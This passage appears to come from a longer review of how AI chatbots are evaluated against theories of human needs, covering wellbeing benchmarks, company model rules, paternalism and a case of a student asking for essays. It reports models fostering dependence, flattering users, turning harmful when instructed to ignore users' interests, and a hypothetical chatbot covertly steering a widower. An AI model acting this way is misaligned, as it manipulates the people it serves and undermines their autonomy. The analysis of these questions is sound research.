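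Hilliard and colleagues combined the seven scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the seventh root, so that a strong score on one part of life would not hide a weak score on another. In practice this changes little. The ordinary average of o3's seven scores is 73, only one point higher than the geometric mean. A model that scored 100 on six parts and 43 on the seventh would still get 89 overall, almost the 90 that the researchers set as a "somewhat arbitrary" target. A theory of needs would suggest a threshold for each part, which would show that the model had failed one.

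### How the tests work and what models score

AI models wrote most of the material in these tests. For each of HumanAgencyBench's six behaviours, GPT-4.1 wrote and rated 3,000 messages, and the researchers kept the 2,000 with the highest ratings. They sorted these into 500 groups of similar messages and used one from each. The grader starts each reply at 10 points and deducts points for each fault. For example, a statistics student asks for help with a puzzling result but doesn't want a direct explanation. A reply loses 7 points for giving the full answer and 4 for asking no guiding questions. One model suggested an experiment the student could try and scored 10, while another explained the result and scored 0.

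By contrast, about 69% of the questions in the Flourishing AI Benchmark have fixed answers, many of them from existing exams in subjects such as anatomy and philosophy. These questions test knowledge. A model could answer every anatomy question correctly and still flatter its users or encourage them to depend on it.

ImpactBench is more realistic because its conversations last for several turns. It has 809 "metrics", each describing one helpful or harmful behaviour, and it tests models on each one in six scenarios, three with teenagers and three with adults. Another AI model plays the user and follows a hidden plan to push the model under test into failing. A test with single messages would have missed what happened in one conversation, where a model gave balanced advice about a job offer, then told the user to turn it down after the user pressed for an answer.

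Researchers have checked AI graders by comparing them with people. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people rate 900 replies, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The AI grader's agreement with the average human rating was 0.58, while each person's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32. MIT Media Lab reports that the majority view of an outside expert panel matched ImpactBench's judge in 83% of cases, but the experts' agreement with one another ranged from 0.12 to 0.54, depending on the metric. The AI graders seem to match majority opinion fairly well, but the low agreement among people suggests that the behaviours themselves are hard to define, which a better grader wouldn't solve.

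The ten models in ImpactBench, which include Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, were better at helping than at avoiding harm:

| Area | Showed the helpful behaviour | Avoided the harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| All areas | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |
| Physical health | 72.9% | 34.9% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |

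Models scored lowest for helpful behaviour in the two areas closest to autonomy and competence. They often did a student's analysis, or recommended a choice when the user's own reasoning mattered. In emotional conversations, they avoided encouraging the user to keep talking only 1.7% of the time. The simulated users were trying to make the models fail, so these figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

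HumanAgencyBench tested older models, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus. Average scores ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for respecting unusual values. More capable models did not always do better. Three versions of Claude 3.5 scored 89% to 94% for keeping social boundaries, which includes declining to become a user's romantic partner, but Claude 4 models scored 12% to 24%. Developers can evidently train models to keep these boundaries, but can lose the behaviour in the next generation.

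Instructions can also override a model's good behaviour, and a company that builds a companion app on someone else's model can write its own instructions. ForkLog reports that all 15 models in HumaneBench behaved acceptably under normal conditions, but about two-thirds turned harmful when they were instructed to ignore people's interests. Only GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 continued to behave well.

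### Whether a high score helps users

Nobody has shown that people become more autonomous, capable or connected by using a model that scores well on any of these four tests. MIT Media Lab acknowledges this about ImpactBench. Sturgeon and colleagues leave the effects on users to future trials and advise developers against training models to score higher. In *The measurement problem we can't ignore*, the creator of HumaneBench writes that a test with single messages cannot show whether a model fosters dependence, because that requires tracking over time.

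There is good reason to doubt that the scores predict how a chatbot affects its users. A student who gets guiding questions instead of an answer may learn more, or may switch to a chatbot that will write the essay. A user who has to make her own decision may feel more in control or more anxious.

The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues gives some support to metrics about emotional dependence. People became more attached to chatbots that behaved warmly, without becoming measurably less lonely. But the trial changed the chatbot's whole manner at once, so it can't show whether pet names or invitations to keep talking did any harm by themselves.

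For a direct check, researchers could randomly assign people to use a high-scoring or a low-scoring model for several months. They could measure learning by giving both groups an exam without AI, and relatedness by comparing questionnaire answers with how often people saw their friends. Needs theory would be more useful here than it has been in writing the tests, because it identifies what should improve in people's lives if a model's behaviour is good for them.

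### Company rules

Company rules affect models more directly than outside tests do, because developers use the rules in training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in January 2026, says that it plays a crucial role in training. It says Claude should address "the needs of those it is helping", and lists five things to consider: what the person is asking for, the goal behind the request, their unstated preferences, their autonomy and their well-being. The first three are wants, or goal needs that depend on wants. For example, if a programmer asks Claude to fix one bug, Claude should mention others it notices, because the programmer presumably wants the whole program to work.

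Well-being is the concept in Claude's constitution that comes closest to welfare needs. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to consider a user's "long-term flourishing" as well as their immediate interests. If a programmer mentions that their boss will fire them unless the code works, Claude might respond to the stress as well as the bug. Claude should avoid flattery and be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. The constitution relies on humanity's "accumulated wisdom" about how to be good for someone, rather than on a list of needs or a threshold.

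In the constitution, autonomy means a user's right to make decisions about their own life. A critic in Lawfare objects that this and other values in the document are distinctly Western. SDT's defenders answer a similar objection by saying that autonomy means willingness, not independence. Anthropic cannot use that reply as the constitution is written, because a right to decide is closer to independence. *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, by Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, criticises the constitution for not defining its ethical terms and recommends human rights law as a source of definitions. A theory of needs could be another source, at least for "wellbeing".

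OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, the *Model Spec*, also mention autonomy and relationships without a theory of either. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, a 2025 announcement, says models should "empower users to make their own best decisions". Under the October 2025 version of the rules, models should support users' real-world relationships. OpenAI has since added four principles for teenagers, including one to encourage offline relationships, according to *OpenAI outlines how it wants ChatGPT to talk to teens*.

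The distinction between needs and satisfiers could improve that last rule. An offline friendship is usually a good satisfier for relatedness, but it isn't the only one. A teenager who is too ill to leave home, or the only gay pupil in a small school, may have close friends online who care about them. Relatedness depends on whether the other person cares, so ChatGPT should treat these friends differently from a companion chatbot, even though neither is offline.

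The two companies' rules are most alike on dependence. Askell and colleagues allow any reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn to write it, but Claude should teach a person who has said they want to improve. This is a test of informed preferences, and it works well for code because programming is not a basic need on any of the lists.

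The test works less well for the widower, who might endorse his evening conversations with Claude even after careful thought, because he no longer wants other company. Under a separate instruction in the constitution, Claude should provide emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other support in their life. That would justify asking about his old friend. But the instruction doesn't specify how often Claude should raise the subject if he keeps changing it, and Askell and colleagues also warn against paternalism. According to SDT, he needs closeness to other people whether or not he wants it, which gives Claude a reason to persist. But the evidence that everyone needs relatedness is patchy, and he may know better than Claude whether he is an exception.

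## Who decides what a person needs

Suppose the widower's doctor, his neighbour and his chatbot all conclude that he needs company, and he tells each of them that he doesn't. Critics of needs theories worry that such theories support *paternalism*, which means interfering with people for their own good. Their objection runs roughly like this:

1. What a person needs does not depend on what they believe or want.
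2. Other people can therefore know what someone needs, and sometimes know it better than that person does.
3. Needs matter more than wants.
4. Other people may therefore meet someone's needs against their wishes.

The critics find the fourth step unacceptable and conclude that needs should not guide policy. But replacing needs with informed preferences would not avoid the problem. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* points out that theories based on informed desires raise the same worry, because what a person would want if they knew more can differ from what they want now.

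The first step is the easiest to accept. *Needs, harms, and liberalism* (McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi, 2025) holds that people can be wrong about their own needs. But a fact about needs may apply to only one person, such as a patient who needs dialysis. The widower's neighbour may be right that everyone needs company and still not know how much company the widower needs, or whose. The paper also treats needs as only the core of a conscious being's welfare, so other parts of welfare may depend on the person's own point of view.

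### Whether other people know better

If people felt their needs the way they feel pain, each person would be the best judge of their own. McLeod notes that this would conveniently answer the charge of paternalism, but wanting an answer to that charge is not evidence that people feel their needs. In his example, Al sees a pub during a long country walk and says he needs a drink. Al feels thirst and infers the need from it. If he knows that his medicine causes thirst, he can no longer make that inference, although he feels the same thirst. Someone with a stomach injury may be thirsty and short of water but need to avoid drinking.

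Feelings can also show that something is wrong without showing what would help. A man with a sore knee may need a painkiller, exercises or surgery, and he can't tell which from the pain. He has to learn that from a doctor, who has seen what happened to other patients with similar knees. But the doctor depends on him to say where and when it hurts. McLeod therefore holds that people normally know their everyday needs better than others do, though he allows that someone else may know of a need they have missed. Watkins and Human cite him as questioning whether people can know their needs at all, which overstates his view.

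Psychologists have tested one part of this self-knowledge, which is whether people know how much each psychological need affects them. Neubauer, Lerche and colleagues (2020), in *What Do You (Think You) Need?*, ran two studies with 1,281 participants in total. Everyone rated 18 statements about SDT's three needs, such as "When I take on and master hard challenges, I feel particularly good". The first study, of 179 students, mainly tested the questionnaire. In the second, 1,102 German hobby musicians also kept an online diary for ten days, recording each evening how far their needs had been satisfied or frustrated and what mood they had been in. The researchers could then compare two things for each musician:

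- the *perceived* effect of a need, meaning how strongly the musician believed it affected them
- the *experienced* effect, meaning how much their mood differed on days when the need was better or worse met than usual for them

The two were only weakly related. Musicians who expected frustration to upset them more showed a slightly stronger link between frustration and bad moods, for all three needs. For satisfaction, the researchers found this pattern only for relatedness, and the effect was small. For example, two musicians might differ by two points, on a seven-point scale, in how much they think closeness lifts their mood. On a day when both feel one point closer to people than usual, the mood of the musician who expects the bigger lift would rise by only about 0.06 points more, on a five-point scale.

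People's beliefs about how satisfaction would affect them explained less than 3% of the differences in how it did affect them, a correlation of no more than about 0.17. Measurement problems could partly explain the weak link. Nearly everyone expected satisfaction to make them feel good, so their beliefs varied little. The diary also measured good mood with the words "active", "determined", "attentive", "inspired" and "alert". A musician who feels contented after an evening with friends might correctly say that closeness makes her feel good, yet not score highly on any of these words.

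Even at face value, the results don't show that people are ignorant of their needs. Most musicians felt better on days when their needs were better met, as they expected. But they were poor at judging whether a need affected them more than it affected other people. Hardly anyone does what that judgment requires, which is to remember a fair sample of days when the need was well or poorly met, recall how they felt on each, and work out how closely the two were related.

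All the information came from the musicians' own diaries. The researchers' advantage was that they added it up, and they could have told the musicians the result. A chatbot that helped someone keep a diary could likewise point out that they tend to be happier on days when they see their brother. So the second step of the objection is sometimes true, but often the remedy is to tell people what they have missed.

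### From knowing to interfering

Griffin's scholars, who would rather have a library extension than exercise equipment, may know that they need exercise but care more about the library. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Griffin thinks that they should weigh their needs against the rest of their well-being themselves, because the well-being is theirs. His example therefore challenges the third step, that needs matter more than wants, and would do so even if a university's managers knew everything about the scholars' health.

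The example is most persuasive when the unmet need is mild and the people who decide are the ones who will live with the result. If one scholar has heart disease and her colleagues outvote her, they have decided how much her need matters. Someone could also agree that the managers should build the library but still think they should stop a delirious scholar from walking out of hospital.

Even if a need matters more than a want, it doesn't follow that anyone may impose it. McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi defend the principle that preventing harm to others is one legitimate reason for the state or society to use coercion, though not always a sufficient one. They define harming someone as damaging that person's capacity to meet their needs, or creating or prolonging conditions that interfere with it. Merely offending someone does neither, so it isn't harm.

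On this account, the widower harms nobody by staying at home, so the principle gives no reason to force visitors on him. It doesn't settle whether his own good could be a reason. John Stuart Mill held that preventing harm to others is the *only* reason for coercing an adult. McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi reject that stricter claim, but for reasons such as taxation for public goods, which has little to do with paternalism. The fourth step therefore requires an argument that a theory of needs doesn't supply.

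Children are different because a parent has a duty to meet a child's needs or to help the child become able to meet them. A four-year-old's preference for sweets does not remove that duty.

### Letting people take part

Braybrooke, like Doyal and Gough, includes the people in need among those who decide what people need, although critics often assume that an outside agency will decide. Gough, in *Lists and thresholds*, explains that experts' knowledge has to be combined with the experience of the people affected. For example, engineers may know how much water a village needs, while the women who fetch it know that the path to the proposed well is dangerous at night.

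Doyal and Gough limit this participation by allowing compromise over policy but not over the general character of basic needs. The villagers can help decide where the well goes, but not whether health is a basic need. This limit is less restrictive than it sounds. Soper (1993) observes in *A Theory of Human Need*, a review of Doyal and Gough's book, that the more abstract a claim about universal needs is, the less controversial it tends to be and the less it guides what anyone should provide. Few people mind being told that they need health. They object when an official chooses their meals, and Doyal and Gough give them a say in choosing such satisfiers. But a vote can still go against someone, so people who take part in a decision don't necessarily consent to it.

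A second reply is that people also need autonomy, so overriding their choices leaves a need unmet. *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare* states that all theoretical accounts include a need for personal autonomy. That is too strong, since autonomy isn't one of Maslow's five groups, but most of the lists include it in some sense.

How much protection autonomy gives depends on how it is defined. For Doyal and Gough, it is the capacity to deliberate and choose, and a person who has to wear a seat belt keeps that capacity. In SDT, it is the experience of acting willingly, which open interference clearly frustrates but hidden interference may not. If a chatbot steered the widower towards a lunch club while letting him think it was his own idea, he would feel that he was acting freely.

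Needs also have thresholds, above which they count as met. Suppose a woman's autonomy is at 0.8 and the threshold is 0.6. If somebody overrules her on one matter and her autonomy falls to 0.7, her need is still met on a strict reading. Appealing to a need for autonomy works much better for a care home resident whose staff already decide when she eats, washes and goes to bed. To explain what is wrong with overruling the first woman, we need something like a right to decide, which does not come from a list of needs.

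Gough concedes that he and Doyal made too little of Sen's distinction between functionings and capabilities, which would weaken the remaining charge of paternalism. Nussbaum uses the distinction to argue that governments should give adults the opportunity to meet their needs and leave them free not to take it. The widower, for example, is free to ignore the lunch club, provided somebody has told him about it. She accepts more compulsion for children, such as mandatory schooling. This seems the best of the replies, but its weakness is that people can lose some abilities by not using them.

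### A student who wants finished homework

Leila, who is 19, asks a chatbot to write her weekly practice essay. It doesn't count towards her degree and her university allows AI, so she isn't cheating. The chatbot could follow one of three policies:

- Do what she asks.
- Tell her that she will miss the practice, then write the essay if she still wants it.
- Refuse to write it, perhaps offering to help her write it herself.

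*SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models to follow a written specification, includes a principle close to the second policy. Under this principle, the model should make risks clear and then respect the user's choice, because users live with the consequences of decisions about their own lives.

None of the theories covered so far was designed for chatbots, but each has implications for Leila, and for a twelve-year-old who wants the same service every week:

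| Theory | Leila, one essay | Twelve-year-old, every essay |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | Write it | Write them |
| Informed preferences | Inform, then write it | Unclear, since a child may not grasp the cost |
| Colton's definition of need | Write it, since one essay hardly matters | Refuse, since the child needs most of the practice |
| Doyal and Gough | Inform, then write it | Refuse, since schooling builds the capacity to choose |
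| SDT | Inform, then write it | Refuse, explain why, and help the child write |

According to SDT, a finished essay gives Leila no experience of being effective, but a refusal frustrates her autonomy. Telling her what she would miss and letting her choose gives some weight to both competence and autonomy. For the child, the loss of competence is much larger, and explaining the refusal may make it feel less controlling.

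Barry would first ask what Leila needs the essay for. A finished essay serves her well if she only wants to see what a good one looks like, but it defeats her purpose if she wants to learn to argue. Asking her would often be better than any of the three policies, because it could show that she and the chatbot don't disagree.

McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi's definition of harm gives a less certain answer. They argue that keeping a jaguar in a zoo typically harms it because it can't use its ability to hunt, even though it probably eats more regularly than it would in the wild. A chatbot that writes all of Leila's essays is a little like the zookeeper, since she gets the essays without practicing writing. But unlike the jaguar, she can leave, by closing the chat and starting to write. If the chatbot refused to write the essays, that wouldn't harm her under their definition, because they distinguish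 harming someone from failing to benefit them.

The case gets harder if Leila returns every week. Suppose she has 30 practice essays in a year and must write at least 20 herself to pass an exam taken without AI, and that failing would make her life go badly for some time. She can hand over any ten. On Colton's definition, she doesn't need to write the first essay, but if she has already handed over ten, she needs to write the eleventh. A chatbot that judges each request separately would write all 30. It would deprive her of practice she needed, though no single request would show that she needed to write that essay herself.

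To do better, the chatbot would have to remember her earlier requests. It could then warn her when the warning matters, instead of attaching the same advice to every essay until she stops reading it. It would still miss any essays that another chatbot had written. For an adult, this version of the second policy seems the best of the three. A refusal would be easier to defend if she had asked for one in advance, as Alice did with fast food.

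Informing people can also turn into deciding for them. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), a paper on inferring users' motivations from their behaviour, warns that AI systems often state subjective judgements with authority. An AI that tells Leila "You need to write this yourself" makes its judgement sound like a fact about her. It could instead give her a reason to weigh, such as "Students who skip the practice often struggle in the exam", if that is true.

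Sharma and colleagues describe a group of conversations, ranging from roughly 10 to more than 200 exchanges, in which people repeatedly sought Claude's permission for choices about spending, dating, careers and gaming. Claude told them what they "should" and "must" do without bringing them back to their own values, and the users often replied with phrases such as "I'll do it". They handed over the decision even though nobody had refused them anything or overridden their wishes.

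### The power to define needs

Watkins and Human point out that a medical AI has much more power when it determines and ranks a patient's needs than when it only offers options. A patient who hears "you need surgery" is less likely to ask about physiotherapy than one who hears that surgery is one of two treatments. Political philosophers have made a similar complaint about governments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kenneth Minogue warned in 1963 that officials could use claims of need to expand their role indefinitely at the expense of individual freedom.

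A company whose chatbot has a hundred million users can apply one definition of need to more people than any doctor could. If the definition is wrong for 5% of users, it is wrong for five million people. They will also find it harder to get an independent second opinion. If two doctors each misjudge one patient in 20 and their mistakes are unrelated, both will misjudge the same patient only once in 400 cases. But someone who consults the same model twice may get the same mistake both times, and a rival model trained on similar data may repeat it.

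A company that sells a companion chatbot also has a business interest in how needs are defined. The evidence doesn't yet settle whether relatedness requires mutual care or only felt closeness, so the company could choose the definition that suits it without contradicting any established finding.

McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi's discussion of dependence suggests one limit on this power. They hold that people who make an animal dependent on them owe it a duty of care that they would not owe a wild one. By a similar argument, a company that makes people rely on its chatbot for companionship or decisions would owe them more than a shop owes its customers, including some effort to keep them able to manage without the chatbot.

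Following Doyal and Gough's approach to participation, a company could publish the list of needs it uses, with the evidence for each, and ask panels of users how the system should respond when a need conflicts with a request. The panels would have to include people with unusual needs, whom a simple majority could overlook. But no panel could settle what a particular user needs. The system would have to infer that from information about the user's life, and *Behavior Latticing* warns that others could use such inferences for surveillance or persuasion. It recommends explicit consent and user control over what the system collects, and suggests that users could edit the actions the system proposes.

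A system could also let users correct what it has inferred about them. The widower would probably delete the word "lonely". If the system accepts the correction, it may stop suggesting the one thing that would help him. If it keeps the judgement but hides it from him, he can no longer dispute it.
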